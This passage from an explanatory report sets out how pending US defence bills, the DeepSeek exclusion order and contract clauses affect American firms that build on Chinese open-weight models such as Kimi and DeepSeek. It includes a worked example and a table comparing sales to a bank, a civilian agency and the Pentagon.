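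If the rule works, American companies that build on Chinese weights may have to wait longer for the next model, though they can keep every model they have downloaded. Closed labs and American open-model developers such as Reflection AI would have more time before a cheap substitute caught up.

### Bills in Congress

Congress was meanwhile working on its annual defence bill, which could set stricter rules for the Pentagon and its suppliers. By 15 October the full House had passed its version for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and provisions often change or disappear at that stage.

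Section 1651 of the Senate version defines "derivative models". Any restriction on Chinese AI needs such a definition because few companies sell a Chinese model unchanged. If a law named only the models that Chinese companies publish, a contractor could fine-tune Kimi briefly, rename it and argue that it was now an American model.

A broad definition could instead cover models with only a loose connection to Kimi. A fine-tuned or quantized copy plainly derives from Kimi, but a merged model may combine it with four others, and a distilled model may contain none of its weights. If lawmakers included distilled models, an American developer could fall under the restriction for training on a few thousand of Kimi's answers, which investigators would find very difficult to prove.

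The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) is a separate House bill, so it would have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Senators have also proposed a bill that would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and another that would have the Commerce Department track chips to check that nobody diverts them.

### What an American company may do

As of early December 2026, a private American company may generally download, run and fine-tune a Chinese lab's published weights, build products on them and host them for other businesses. Udinmwen notes that the DeepSeek order does not apply to private computers or personal use. The wider restrictions that officials discussed in July have not taken effect.

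The company still has to follow the model's licence, and some dealings with the lab itself are restricted. Sending controlled technology to Zhipu requires a licence from Commerce, while downloading GLM-5.3 does not. A 2025 Justice Department rule also restricts some transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to Chinese companies. A hospital that sent thousands of patient records to Moonshot's service could break that rule. If it ran K3 on its own computers, the records would not go to Moonshot.

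Government work is the main exception. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains the standard contract clause that enforces orders like the one against DeepSeek. A contractor may not supply a banned product to the government or use one in performing the contract. It must also keep checking the government's contracting website for new orders.

Suppose an American firm fine-tunes a Kimi model to review documents and sells the software to a bank and to the Pentagon. No federal order prevents the sale to the bank. The firm may need an agreement with Moonshot if it sells hosted access to K3 and its revenue exceeds the licence's $20 million limit. The bank will probably ask where the model runs and who has tested it, since regulators expect banks to manage the risks from their suppliers.

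The DeepSeek order does not apply to the Pentagon sale, because it names a different company and covers only civilian agencies. The sale could still be prohibited, since the Defense Department can issue its own exclusion orders, a contract can forbid Chinese components, and military systems have their own security rules. The firm would have to check all of these before bidding. If Congress adopts a restriction that includes derivative models, fine-tuning Kimi would not exempt it.

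The position changes if the firm starts from DeepSeek's weights instead.

| Customer | Software built on Kimi | Software built on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Lawful, subject to Moonshot's licence | Lawful, subject to DeepSeek's licence |
| Civilian agency, such as the Department of Agriculture | The DeepSeek order does not apply, but the agency can set its own conditions | Banned unless CISA approves an exception |
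| Pentagon | Depends on defence rules and the contract | Outside the civilian order, but a law of December 2025 targets DeepSeek in some national security systems |

The firm could sell the DeepSeek version to the bank and a different product to the Department of Agriculture. But its staff could not use the DeepSeek version while working on the department's contract, even if they never delivered it to the department. A small firm might find it simpler to stop using DeepSeek altogether than to keep the work separate, in which case the order would also change what it offers the bank.
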